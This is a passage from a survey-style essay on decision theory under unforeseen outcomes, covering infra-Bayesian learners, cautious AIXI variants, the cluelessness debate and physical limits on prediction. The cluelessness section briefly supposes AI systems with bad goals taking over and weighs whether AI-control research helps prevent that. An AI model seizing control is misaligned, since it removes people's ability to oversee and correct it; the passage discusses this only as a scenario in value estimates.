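where *V* is the highest average reward that any action guarantees under the true hypothesis. In the example, *V* is 0.6 if the extra hypothesis is true and 0.4 if only the original one is. A good learner's regret grows more slowly than *T*, so its average shortfall per round approaches zero. If the world turns out to be kinder than the worst case, the agent may earn more than *V*, but the guarantee doesn't require it to.

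Appel and Kosoy showed which classes of partial hypotheses allow regret to grow clearly slower than *T*. For reinforcement learning with a finite number of states and actions, they reduced the growth rate from *T*^(2/3) to about √*T*. When *T* is a million rounds, this reduces regret from 10,000 to about 1,000, ignoring constant factors. However, their algorithm may take far too long to run.

In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak found a case that a computer can handle. The hypotheses are linear equations connecting the agent's action to the average outcome, and the possible actions and outcomes each form a ball. Their learner runs in polynomial time, with regret of about √*T*. They proved a *T*^(2/3) bound mostly by themselves, and the AI model GPT-6 Astra improved it. Small changes make the problem NP-hard, which means that no efficient algorithm exists unless P equals NP. One such change is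 replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the natural shape for probabilities over a finite list. Finding the best action is then hard even for an agent that already knows which hypothesis is true.

Partial hypotheses are also useful for pure prediction. For example, a rule might predict the label of each picture in a series without predicting which picture comes next. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) discusses a theorem of Kosoy's about a forecaster that, under certain conditions, converges to whichever of its partial hypotheses are true.

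Infra-Bayesianism also avoids the painted-coin problem, in which an agent using maximin would pay not to look at the coin before taking a bet that wins 12 for heads and loses 10 for tails. Suppose the claim lands face up. Ordinary updating discards the case in which the denial landed face up, but an infra-Bayesian agent keeps the value its plan would have had in that case. Let *q* be the probability that the claim is true. Accepting the bet contributes 11*q* − 5 to the plan's expected value if the claim is face up and 6 − 11*q* if the denial is, for a total of 1 whatever *q* is. Refusing now would leave only 6 − 11*q*, which could be as low as −5. The agent therefore accepts as planned and has no reason to avoid looking.

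### When a hypothesis stops predicting

When a program in AIXI's prior stops predicting partway through a history, its probabilities for what comes next add up to less than 1. The missing probability is usually treated as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter compare this with a second reading, in which the program has failed to make a prediction and the agent is totally ignorant of how to divide the missing probability among the possible continuations. Each way of dividing it gives an ordinary probability distribution, so the agent has a set of distributions.

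Suppose a history can continue in three ways, with utilities of 10, 4 and 2, and a hypothesis gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1. The remaining 0.2 is missing. The Choquet integral, a kind of average that works even when probabilities don't add up to 1, builds the expected utility in layers:

2 × 1 + (4 − 2) × 0.7 + (10 − 4) × 0.3 = 5.2

The agent is sure to get at least 2, so the first layer counts in full. It has a probability of at least 0.7 of getting 4 or more, and of at least 0.3 of getting 10, so the Choquet integral is 2 + 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 6 = 5.2. Giving all the missing probability to the worst continuation produces the same result, so maximising the Choquet integral is a form of maximin. If the agent instead treats the missing probability as the chance of a death with a utility of 0, the expected utility is 4.8. If it rescales the three probabilities to add up to 1, the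 expected utility is 6.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral gives AIXI's standard value function when the possible rewards are a finite set of non-negative numbers that includes 0. The worst continuation is then a reward of 0 forever, which is worth no more than death.

If every possible reward is above 0, the two readings can lead to different actions. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1, while a risky one is equally likely to give 2 or end the interaction. The first reward counts for one half, the second for one quarter, and so on. Always taking the safe action is worth 1. On the death reading, always taking the risky one is worth 2/3, so the agent should play safe. On the ignorance reading, the worst continuation still gives a reward of 1 at every step, which raises the value of the risky policy to 4/3. The agent should then take the risk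 even though it assumes the worst, because the worst outcome it can represent is fairly good.

The ignorance reading has an advantage in computability. Wyeth and Hutter prove that an algorithm can approximate the Choquet value from below if the utility function is continuous and never negative, and if an algorithm can approximate both it and the agent's probabilities from below. The same isn't true in general of the standard value function on the death reading, for example when some rewards are negative. Wyeth and Hutter note that the result doesn't directly improve the best known approximations of AIXI, so the practical benefit is small. They also doubt that ignorance by itself justifies pessimism, and suggest looking for a principled way to rescale the probabilities instead.

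### What counts as unmodelled, and what caution costs

The pessimistic agent and the golden-handcuffs agent are cautious about events that have never happened, although their priors contain programs that describe those events. An infra-Bayesian agent is cautious about whatever its hypotheses leave open, and Wyeth and Hutter's agent is cautious about probability that its hypotheses fail to assign. None of this caution extends to outcomes that the agent cannot represent. For example, an infra-Bayesian version of the conservationist could have a hypothesis about the moth and the cactus that left open what would happen to native plants. That hypothesis would make her cautious about native plants only if her description of outcomes already included them.

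All of these designs also set a floor on the value an outcome can have. Cohen and Hutter's is a reward of 0, Ebtekar and Cohen's is −*L*, and the others use the lowest value on the agent's scale. The floor keeps the worst case finite, but the agent can't distinguish between outcomes below it. Suppose a hypothesis about the gene drive assigns probability 0.90 to success and 0.09 to the foreseen damage, leaving 0.01 unassigned. If those are the only outcomes the agent can value, the Choquet integral assigns the missing 0.01 to the foreseen damage and values release at 7.0, however bad the unlisted outcome is. If the designers want the agent to guard against an outcome worth −1,000, they have to extend the scale that far, which requires a view about *v*.

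There is little experimental evidence on how much caution reduces an agent's performance. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm for approximating their agent, but only with very simple models is it practical. *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (Cohen, 2023) develops a faster statistical method for measuring uncertainty, which such agents would need. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent is not computable, though they hope that neural networks could imitate it.

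Aryal and colleagues built a working infra-Bayesian agent, which they describe as the first for reinforcement learning. It handles only small sets of hypotheses and problems in which earlier actions don't change later ones. They tested it on two slot machines that paid 1 with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the better machine also occasionally cost the player 1,000. The agent did not use a probability of being in a risky world.

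When 99 per cent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a catastrophe rate of 4 per cent. A Bayesian agent that knew the true share of risky worlds did exactly as well, but one that put the share at 1 per cent had a catastrophe rate of 65 per cent. When only 1 per cent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had no catastrophes, compared with a rate of 1.5 per cent for a Bayesian agent that knew the true share. But the infra-Bayesian agent kept avoiding a machine that was nearly always safe, so its median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for the Bayesian agent.

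## The view that too many unlisted outcomes leave options unranked

The methods described so far all need some limit on what the agent has left out. Using a set of probabilities requires limits on the catch-all's probability and value, and the cautious designs require a lowest possible reward. Defenders of the fourth view think an agent sometimes has no grounds for any limit narrow enough to settle its choice, and that it should then suspend judgment.

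### Cluelessness

This view grew out of a debate about doing good. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman objected to consequentialism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences. In his example, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman, and some two thousand years later one of her descendants is Adolf Hitler. The bandit could not have foreseen this. Almost any act can have such distant effects, because it changes when some people meet and have children, and therefore which people exist in later centuries. Lenman argued that if these effects decide whether an act was right, we have hardly any idea which acts are right.

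Hilary Greaves replied in 2016 that many of these cases are harmless. Helping a stranger across the road might delay a driver and lead, generations later, to the birth of a tyrant, but not helping is just as likely to lead to one. Greaves called this simple cluelessness and thought an agent could treat such effects as cancelling out. Complex cluelessness is harder to deal with. Paying for bed nets saves children from malaria, which affects the size of the population, the economy and politics. There are serious arguments both that these later effects are good and that they are bad. An agent that doesn't know how to weigh those arguments has no reason to think the effects cancel out.

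In a paper on maximality, Mogensen compared a charity that provides bed nets with one that grants wishes to seriously ill children. Maximality doesn't require an altruist to prefer the bed nets if the evidence allows even one probability distribution under which they do worse in the long run. Mogensen concluded that we have no compelling decision theory that gives due weight to both the far future and our uncertainty about it and still supports the usual advice on where to give.

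These arguments concern effects that people can name. In a 2025 series of essays, DiGiovanni extended the arguments to effects that nobody has thought of and effects that people can picture only vaguely.

### The unawareness argument

In June 2026, DiGiovanni restated the argument as three premises about an impartial altruist choosing between two acts, A and B. An impartial altruist counts everyone's welfare equally, wherever and whenever they live.

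Under the normative premise, the altruist may prefer A because of its consequences only if they in some sense expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up every possible consequence of both acts, would give A the higher expected value. This expectation can be rough and informal. But a rule of thumb that favours A is not enough unless the altruist has reason to think the rule picks out acts with better total consequences.

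The conceptual premise is that an altruist with a coarse enough picture of the consequences has no grounds for expecting A's ideal figure to be higher than, lower than or equal to B's. They could name a figure if someone insisted, but it would be arbitrary, because their evidence would support many others equally well. The empirical premise is that our picture of any two acts' total consequences is this coarse. If all three premises are true, no impartial altruist today is justified in preferring any act to any other for the sake of its total consequences.

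The dispute about the empirical premise is mostly about how widely reasonable estimates can range. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any reasonable set of probabilities includes one under which work on AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, replies that they underestimate how badly such work could backfire. For example, research on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they have bad goals, might prevent an AI takeover, or it might make companies complacent and speed up the development of dangerous systems. DiGiovanni guesses that it could change the probability of a takeover followed by space settlement by anything from −2 to +1 percentage points. If that outcome has a value of −1,000, this effect alone makes the research worth between −10 and +20.

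That range is based on the assumption that a takeover would be bad. DiGiovanni doubts that we can be sure of even this from an impartial point of view, because "humans settle space" and "AIs settle space" each cover futures that differ enormously in value. An altruist therefore needs to know both that an outcome is worth aiming for and that the act will make it more likely without also causing something worse.

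DiGiovanni admits making up the figures and says that this is the point, since no evidence supports a narrower range. But made-up ranges that include zero only show what follows if the right range includes zero, not that it does. The argument then depends on who has the burden of proof, which DiGiovanni puts on anyone who claims that one act is better. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* argues against this by comparing worries about cluelessness with radical scepticism, the doubt that we know anything about the external world. It warns that people who give up every conclusion they can't prove to a sceptic will have almost no beliefs left. The comparison is reasonable as a warning about standards of proof, but we have far more experience of tables and chairs than of the total consequences of an act.

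### What the argument leaves alone

The conclusion applies only to someone who judges acts by all their consequences everywhere. DiGiovanni thinks people can still have reasons to be honest or compassionate, and can still pursue more limited goals. An agent that cares only about malaria deaths over the next twenty years could rank releasing the gene drive against waiting, if it understood the mosquitoes well enough. The same agent might have no ranking if it also counted everything the survivors and their descendants would ever do.

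Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has objected that people also lack precise models for ordinary decisions, yet nobody thinks those decisions are hopeless. DiGiovanni answers that the difference is one of degree. We can trust a judgment if we understand the main mechanisms at work and similar judgments have a good record. We should stop trusting it when the ranking of options depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. DiGiovanni thinks that we have neither the understanding nor the record to judge an act's total consequences, and that altruists have repeatedly discovered considerations that made a seemingly good project seem bad.

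A little evidence in favour of an act doesn't help much in ranking it either. Gregory Lewis, a doctor and researcher, argues that we should follow our hunches about which acts are better if they are even slightly more accurate than chance. But suppose an act's expected value could be anywhere from −100 to +100, and a hunch raises every figure in that range by 1. The new range runs from −99 to +101, so the act still might be better or worse than doing nothing. A precise Bayesian whose estimate started at exactly 0 would now have a reason to act.

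### Why the unknowns may not cancel

The most natural reply is to treat the unlisted considerations as cancelling out. MacAskill has said something like this about how our acts change who is born, where the two sides look symmetrical. It is unclear whether the same reply works for the catch-all.

DiGiovanni's example is a campaign for the welfare of digital minds, AI systems that might have morally important experiences. The campaign could prevent a vast amount of suffering. Suppose a campaigner has thought about this benefit and assumes that whatever they haven't thought of makes no difference on average. Then they realise that public sympathy for AI systems might make it easier for AIs with bad goals to take over. This is a reason to lower their estimate of the campaign's value, but it should also affect their view of what they still haven't thought of.

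The campaigner may have been overlooking harms, in which case there are more to find. Or they may have been overlooking dull benefits because their friends most enjoy discussing clever objections. DiGiovanni lists several biases of this kind. People who like to act may notice reasons for acting, cautious people may notice dangers, and everybody depends on what they happen to read. To keep valuing the unknowns at exactly 0, the campaigner would need these possibilities to balance exactly, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

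In the comments on the June restatement, Robi Rahman replied that this was good news, because if a discovery shows which way our estimates are biased, we can correct them. DiGiovanni answered that the discovery suggests corrections in several directions, so it doesn't show which way the estimates are biased, and that having conflicting reasons to revise an estimate is different from having no reason to revise it.

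A better reply for a precise Bayesian is that an estimate of 0 before a discovery is compatible with a different estimate afterwards, so the broken symmetry doesn't show that the first estimate was a mistake. But once the symmetry is broken, the agent can't appeal to it to get the second estimate. Every real agent has already made many such discoveries, so it needs some other way to arrive at its current estimate.

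Dividing the future into a complete set of categories would remove the catch-all, but the categories would still be coarse. The campaigner might divide it by asking whether people can tell which AI systems are conscious, whether the public wants strict control over them, and whether AIs cooperate with people who treat them well. Ten yes-or-no questions produce 1,024 categories, and twenty produce more than a million. Even then, a category in which AIs cooperate with people who treat them well would include futures where they cooperate a great deal and others where they barely do, and the campaign might be good in some of these futures and bad in others.

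### Mixing options

In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as they can, held a competition for criticisms of the argument. It attracted 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*). The judges were Mogensen, the philosopher Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni, two of whom had helped develop the conclusions being criticised. They awarded three prizes but withheld a larger one, worth up to $50,000, because no essay had significantly changed their minds.

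Elliott Thornley won first place with an argument about adding options. Suppose an altruist's probabilities for some claim run from below 0.01 to above 0.99. They can bet on the claim and save 100 lives if it is true, bet against it and save 100 lives if it is false, or save one life for certain. If the claim's probability is 0.005, betting on it saves half a life in expectation. Neither bet beats the certain rescue under every distribution, so the normative premise doesn't justify preferring either bet to the rescue. But tossing a fair coin to decide between the bets saves 50 lives in expectation, whatever the claim's probability. By DiGiovanni's standard, the altruist should therefore prefer the coin toss to the certain rescue.

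The same thing happened with Ellsberg's urn, where a coin toss between betting on black and betting on yellow is worth 2, more than the sure payment of 1.5. More generally, if an option isn't the best under any distribution in the set, then under mild mathematical conditions some random mixture of the other options beats it under every distribution in the set. Thornley thinks that many real acts are like this. For instance, it is hard to see how reflection alone could lead anyone to think that giving a charity $5 is better than giving either $4.99 or $5.01. Thornley advises choosing an option that is the single best under at least one distribution, such as the distribution you would state if forced to give numbers. For the altruist, this is close to ordinary expected utility maximisation.

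Clifton thought this was a neat argument but gave little weight to being best under one distribution, because the same option may be terrible under another. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one view of the future, but on another it might be better to leave and campaign for a pause. Clifton also doubted that people can tell which options are best under some distribution, and that they must prefer a mixture. Once the coin has landed, the altruist holds a single bet and has no reason to prefer it to the certain rescue.

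The $5 example is also weaker than it looks, because if the altruist thinks a cent makes no difference, the three gifts tie and $5 could still be joint best. But the lives example shows that the argument's conclusion is too broad if a coin toss counts as an option. The lives example doesn't help with a choice between two options that are each best under some distribution, such as releasing the gene drive and waiting under the wide set of distributions used earlier. Thornley's rule allows both. Tossing a coin between them has an expected utility halfway between theirs under every distribution, so it can't be better than both.

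### Degrees of support

Under maximality, one probability distribution can block a preference, however many others support it. Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, imagines a group of beings who will be tortured for life unless someone acts. Depending on the distribution, the act's expected effect ranges from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing all of it. Maximality doesn't rank the act above doing nothing, yet a tiny piece of evidence that ruled out the added nanosecond would produce a full preference for the act.

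Vinding would rather let support for an act come in degrees. For an act that might be better or worse than doing nothing, one simple measure is

degree of support = (lowest expected value + highest expected value) / (highest − lowest)

which runs from −1 to 1. For the gene drive, with a range from −18.1 to +31.9, the degree of support for release is 13.8 / 50, or about 0.28. If an act has a certain benefit of 1 now and long-run effects worth anything from −1,000 to +1,000, the degree is 0.001. The long-run uncertainty weakens the case for the act but doesn't erase it.

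When neither of two acts is better under every distribution, Vinding compares them by dividing the difference between the midpoints of their ranges by half the ranges' combined width. Clifton objected that adding the same background consequences to both acts can reverse the result. Vinding gave an example with four distributions, in which the background is worth −1 under the first two and +1 under the last two.

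| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Midpoint of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| A with background | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| B with background | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

A has the higher midpoint until the background is included, and then B does, although the difference between A and B under each distribution stays the same. Vinding answers that this can happen only where maximality gives no ranking, and that a reversal there may be acceptable because the background changes what the agent can expect overall. This is hard to accept in practice, since events on another continent that the agent can't influence could then decide whether it should release the drive.

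DiGiovanni objects that we may not know the ends of the range well enough to say which is further from zero. In the gene-drive case, the degree of support of 0.28 assumes the catch-all's value can range from −500 to +500. If it could be as low as −1,000, the lowest expected value of release would fall to about −43.1 and the degree of support to about −0.15. An agent that can't choose between those limits can't say whether the evidence favours release. Vinding accepts that this will happen when the degree is close to zero, but expects it to leave many fewer choices unranked than maximality does. That seems right for the torture case, where no reasonable change to the limits would make much difference.

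### Setting aside what nobody can weigh

Bracketing is the idea that an agent should decide based on the consequences it can weigh and set aside the rest. It rejects the normative premise, and its supporters hope it can justify buying bed nets for their near-term benefits even if the long-run effects are unclear. But it is hard to decide which consequences to group together. An altruist could set aside "everything after this century", or could just as well keep one remote danger they feel sure about and set aside everything else.

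An essay by the pseudonymous Impartial Partially, which shared second prize with Vinding's, answers this by grouping consequences by person. The altruist asks which act is better for each person, leaves out everyone for whom the answer is unclear, and adds up the benefits and harms to the rest. A case with three people shows why this is controversial. The numbers are their welfare levels, and the altruist has no idea which of the two states is true.

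| | First person | Second person | Third person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, state 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| A, state 2 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| B, state 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| B, state 2 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

A is certainly better for the first person. Which option is better for each of the others depends on the state, so the altruist ignores them and chooses A. But B gives the higher total in both states. DiGiovanni and the other philosophers who introduced bracketing rejected this version for that reason, and preferred one based on the largest groups of people whose combined welfare the altruist can compare between the options. Here the largest group is all three people, so the altruist chooses B.

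*Impartial Partially* defends choosing A because only the first person has a complaint against either act. Aldred and Tremlett quote Mogensen's doubt about who counts as a person here. Suppose we call whoever would have 20 under B "Twiggy". Twiggy is the third person in state 1 and the second in state 2, and would have 0 under A in either state. Twiggy therefore has a much bigger complaint against A than the first person has against B.

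DiGiovanni found the essay's reasoning attractive but doubted that any well-motivated version of bracketing would guide real choices. A donation for bed nets seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and the altruist can't weigh the two groups against each other. The gene drive has the same problem, because some people will exist only if the agent releases it and others only if it waits. If existing can be good or bad for someone, the altruist can't ignore all of these people, and may be left with large groups on both sides. Bracketing would work better for an act whose effects on the people involved were mostly clear, but the altruist would have little need for it in such a case.

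### Acting in order to learn

Suspending judgment may also be harmful if it stops an agent from learning more. *The Learning Trap*, an essay posted by the software engineer dan.pandori (2026), tests this with simulated agents. Claude Fable 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote the whole essay and the code, and designed the simulations. dan.pandori chose the line of criticism from several the model had proposed, directed the work, reproduced the results and endorsed the argument.

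In the first simulation, an agent has 500 turns. On each turn, it can try one of ten projects, about half of which are harmful, or take a safe option worth 0. Trying a project gives the agent a noisy signal of that project's value. One agent is a precise Bayesian. Two others share a starting set of probabilities, under which each project's expected value could be anywhere from −1.5 to +1.5. The cautious one tries a project only if its lowest expected value is above 0, and otherwise takes the safe option. The free one picks at random from the options that no other option clearly beats.

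Over 300 runs, the precise Bayesian earned about 661 on average and the free agent about 670, a difference that could be due to chance. The cautious agent earned 0 because it never tried a project. The lowest value in each of its estimates started below 0, and it could raise that value only by trying the project. The free agent began with eleven acceptable options (the ten projects and the safe one), and experience eventually reduced them to one.

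The second simulation removed the feedback, so the agents could not learn. They chose once between two acts, with symmetrical evidence. Over 200,000 trials, a best guess did no better than a coin toss. dan.pandori takes this as a point in DiGiovanni's favour and as a reason to ask whether real altruists are in the agents' position.

In the third model, an agent can stay in a familiar setting that yields 1 per turn or enter an unfamiliar one. If the new setting is favourable, it yields 2 per turn. If it isn't, the agent loses 50 once and goes back. Exploring is worthwhile only if the chance of a favourable setting is above about 84 per cent with 10 turns, but this threshold falls to about 9 per cent with 500. If an agent with 500 turns has probabilities for a favourable setting that run from 15 to 90 per cent, exploring is better under every distribution in its set, so it should explore even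 under maximality.

DiGiovanni replied in the comments that the unawareness argument had never implied that an altruist should do nothing. If an altruist can't rank a project against inaction, inaction isn't better either, and they can choose for other reasons. DiGiovanni also pointed out that learning about some new considerations is much easier than learning about all those that could reverse a choice, and that nobody knows how many such reversals there are.

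These replies don't undermine the result about the cautious agent, which is a good argument against treating inaction as a safe default. But the simulations contain no unlisted outcomes. The programmer has specified that the worst outcome in the unfamiliar setting is a loss of 50, and that one visit will reveal it. An agent that releases a gene drive can't undo the release if the first results are bad, and some of the effects it cares about may appear long after it has stopped monitoring.

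### A passing lack or a permanent one

How far the argument applies to a much more capable agent depends on why people are unaware now. Some people are unaware of an outcome only because they haven't thought enough. West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, gives the example of someone who knows that people who give up beef partly switch to eating smaller animals, and that smaller animals spend more days on factory farms for each calorie they provide. That person may never have combined these facts to see that a campaign against beef could increase the time animals spend on such farms. They could work this out without more evidence, and an agent that thought faster would do so sooner.

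West compares this to chess, where the program Stockfish searches for longer if its choice of best move keeps changing. West also argues that people tend to consider the most important points first, so an agent that keeps thinking should eventually expect few large surprises and can bound the probability that its ranking will flip. Pedro Afonso objected in the comments that chess programs have reliable rules of thumb because they have learned from huge numbers of games, while the far future may be unlike anything in an agent's experience. West accepts that the agent's conclusion may still be wrong because its information may be poor.

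Marc Moffett, in a shortlisted essay, asks whether the rest of our unawareness is permanent. Moffett reads DiGiovanni as saying that it is, because any finite agent must describe the future coarsely and so will always need a catch-all. In that case, Moffett argues, no finite agent could meet the normative premise's condition, and it is unreasonable to judge an agent by guidance it could never reach. An altruist who has considered everything within reach may toss a coin, as they would in an exact tie, and still be acting altruistically. If the unawareness is only temporary, DiGiovanni's argument describes our present situation and doesn't apply to every agent.

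DiGiovanni seems to accept that our cluelessness may be temporary. Asked in the comments whether humans would always be clueless, DiGiovanni answered that we probably are at present about any two acts, but that we might be able to compare some of them with much more evidence and better models of the cosmos, which looked very hard to get. This answer does little to weaken the argument about people today, but it means the argument gives no reason in principle why a far more capable agent couldn't rank its options.

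Moffett's coin toss resolves little if the unawareness is permanent. It shows that an altruist can choose in good faith without a ranking, which DiGiovanni need not deny, but not that the act they chose was better supported than the other.

If the problem is temporary, an altruist could save money, do research and leave the hard choices to better-informed successors. Vinding thinks these are among the best-supported strategies, partly because they make it possible to respond to discoveries nobody has made yet. DiGiovanni replies that saving and research also have far-reaching side effects, which a present-day altruist would have to weigh to know that the strategy was better. Vinding's measure gives more guidance here than maximality, but only if the altruist can say that the likely benefits of waiting are larger than the likely harms.

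A more capable agent would also have more to predict. An agent that fully understood the mosquito's ecology might be able to rank release against waiting by the number of malaria deaths. To rank them by all their consequences, it would also have to predict what the survivors and their descendants would do, and how other equally capable agents would respond.

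## Physical, computational and logical limits on predicting every future

In an 1814 essay on probability, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described an intelligence that would know where everything in the universe is and what forces act on it, and would calculate the whole future from that. Later writers called it Laplace's demon. The demon would not need a catch-all, or even probabilities, because its decision table would have a single column. Laplace thought the human mind would "always remain infinitely removed" from such an intelligence.

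An artificial agent might come closer than we can to predicting every future, but any real agent has limited computing power and imperfect instruments, and is itself part of the world it predicts.

### Too many futures to list

Suppose the results of an act depend on 400 yes-or-no facts, such as whether a bat eats a certain mosquito or whether a certain law passes. Each fact doubles the number of possible combinations, so 400 facts produce 2^400 combinations, or about 10^120.

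Lloyd (2002), in *Computational capacity of the universe*, estimates that all the matter in the universe could have performed about 10^120 elementary operations since the big bang. A theorem of quantum mechanics limits a system's operations per second in proportion to its energy. For all the matter close enough for a signal from it to have reached us, the limit is roughly 10^102 operations a second. The universe has existed for a few times 10^17 seconds, so the total is around 10^120. An agent that spent one operation on each combination of 400 true-or-false facts would need about that entire total. The total grows with the square of the universe's age, so a universe ten times older could cover fewer than seven more facts.

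Lloyd's figure is also the minimum a quantum computer would need to simulate the entire universe accurately. A computer that is only a small part of the universe can't run that simulation as fast as events happen, so an agent that wants to predict events before they happen has to leave most of them out of its simulation.

The agent can still calculate or estimate expected utility without evaluating every combination. If the facts are independent and each adds a fixed amount of value, it can add up 400 small products. If the facts interact, it can draw 10,000 futures at random from its model and average their values. When every value lies between 0 and 1, the standard error of that average is at most 0.005, whether the model contains 40 facts or 4,000.

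Sampling works badly for rare events. If an event has a probability of 10^−9 and a utility of −10^12, it lowers the act's expected utility by 1,000, but an agent that draws a million samples has a 99.9 per cent chance of never seeing it. If the event turns up once, the estimate drops by a million, which is 1,000 times too much.

An agent can estimate a rare event's probability with far fewer samples, but only if it already suspects the event. It can sample from an altered model in which the event happens half the time, then give each occurrence a weight of 2 × 10^−9 to compensate. No amount of sampling from a model will produce an outcome that the model leaves out.

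### Chaos

The demon also needs exact measurements, because small errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) calculates how fast they grow on a simplified table where a ball bounces between three round bumpers.

Take two possible paths for the ball, a tiny distance *d* apart. They meet the curved surface of a bumper at slightly different angles, so they leave it in slightly different directions. If the bumpers have radius *R* and are at least a distance *L* apart, then by the next bumper the gap between the paths is at least

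(2*L* / *R*) × *d*

With bumpers of radius 2 cm placed 5 cm apart, an error in the ball's predicted position grows at least fivefold with every bounce. An error the width of an atom, 10^−10 metres, reaches 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than a bumper's radius, so the agent can't tell whether the ball will hit the next bumper or miss it.

More intelligence wouldn't help, because the geometry is already simple. Measuring the ball's position a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about four bounces. Quantum mechanics rules out going much below the width of an atom, because measuring the position more precisely makes the ball's velocity less certain, and the forecast then fails just as quickly.

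### How far ahead anyone could forecast the weather

In pinball, greater precision always buys a little more time, at least until quantum mechanics intervenes. The atmosphere may be worse. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains an argument that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1969. Weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes and treat the air inside each box as uniform. Suppose a model gives good forecasts for 7 days. Halving the size of the boxes brings in smaller swirls of air, but errors in these grow twice as fast, so the improvement adds only 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75 days, and so on:

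7 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 14 days

On this argument, even an unlimited computer could not forecast the weather in detail more than two weeks ahead unless its initial information was perfect. Palmer noted in 2024 that nobody knew whether the equations for moving fluids really impose this limit.

Machine-learning weather models have since provided a new kind of test. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used GraphCast, a model trained on decades of past weather. They ran a forecast from a date in 2020, compared it with what happened, traced the error back to find small changes in the starting conditions that would reduce it, and repeated the process many times. Over 732 starting times, this cut the error at ten days by an average of 86 per cent, and by at least 77 per cent in every case. Longer forecasts from 61 starting times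 were useful for 27.5 days by a common standard and showed some skill up to 33 days. The changes to the starting conditions were about as large as the usual errors in measuring the atmosphere.

Nobody could have made these forecasts in 2020, because finding the right starting conditions required knowing the later weather. Some of the changes to the starting conditions also seem to have corrected faults in GraphCast rather than in the measurements. When Vonich and Hakim put the same starting conditions into another model, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast. They still think the most likely explanation is that large weather systems are predictable for at least 30 days.

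In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to run the weather backwards. The models had useful skill up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for an equivalent forecasting model. Backward prediction should be practically impossible because friction and mixing destroy information about the past. Tiny errors therefore grow very quickly when a computer runs the physical equations in reverse. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the models' success to training data that leave out small, fast movements of air. The models learn a smoother atmosphere than the real one, so their skill may overstate how predictable the real atmosphere is.

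They also compared the four official versions of Pangu-Weather, which use time steps of different lengths. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version with one-hour steps gave useful forecasts for only 2 days, and its errors grew much more like those in physical models. GraphCast's month of skill may therefore depend partly on the same smoothing. Its forecasts did match the real weather, but only after the fitting process had used that weather. The two-week limit is less certain than it was, but nobody has yet beaten it by this margin using only information available when the forecast began.

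The Pangu-Weather result also means that a model can predict better because it leaves out detail. According to Hassanzadeh and colleagues, the coarser models learn how small movements affect large ones on average, without picking up the errors that small movements cause. Adding detail therefore doesn't always improve a model, even for an agent with computing power to spare.

Forecasters can usually estimate good probabilities even when a system is chaotic. They typically run about 50 simulations from slightly different starting conditions, and if 40 produce a storm, forecasters can put its probability at around 80 per cent. Palmer describes how relief agencies now send supplies before a disaster if the forecast probability passes a threshold they chose in advance. Beyond the forecast horizon, forecasters can fall back on how often storms have occurred at that time of year.

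Falling back on long-run frequencies fails for some kinds of chaos. Heninger and Johnson point out in *Superintelligence is not omniscience* (2023) that these frequencies can themselves change unpredictably or depend on how the system started. If a gene drive could push an ecosystem into any of several lasting states, records from the old state might be little help in predicting the new one.

### Inference that takes too long

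An agent could have a compact model and perfect measurements and still be unable to calculate probabilities from the model. A Bayesian network, for example, is a diagram of facts connected by arrows, with a table for each fact that gives its probability given the facts that point to it. The network can describe a complicated situation compactly, but calculating an answer from it may be much harder.

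Suppose a network has 100 independent facts, each true with probability 1/2, and a catastrophe that happens only if those facts meet a long list of conditions. The probability of catastrophe is 2^−100, or about 10^−30, if exactly one combination of facts meets all the conditions, and 0 if none does. To distinguish these cases, the agent has to determine whether any combination meets all the conditions. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that deciding whether an event in a network has any chance of happening is NP-hard, so no efficient method works for every network unless P equals NP.

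Many computer scientists also believed that puzzles of this kind take exponential time in the worst case. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the best-known version of that belief, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with a machine-checked proof. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow discussed the proof that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Whether P equals NP is still open, so Cooper's result stands. A method faster than exponential could also still be too slow. One that needed 2^√*n* steps for *n* facts would take about 10^30 steps when *n* is 10,000.

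This is awkward for an agent that would spend resources to prevent any sufficiently bad catastrophe, however unlikely, but not an impossible one. The agent needs to know whether a probability is exactly zero, and there may be no practical way to find out. Ignoring outcomes whose probability is below a fixed threshold doesn't solve the problem, because deciding whether a probability is above the threshold is also NP-hard.

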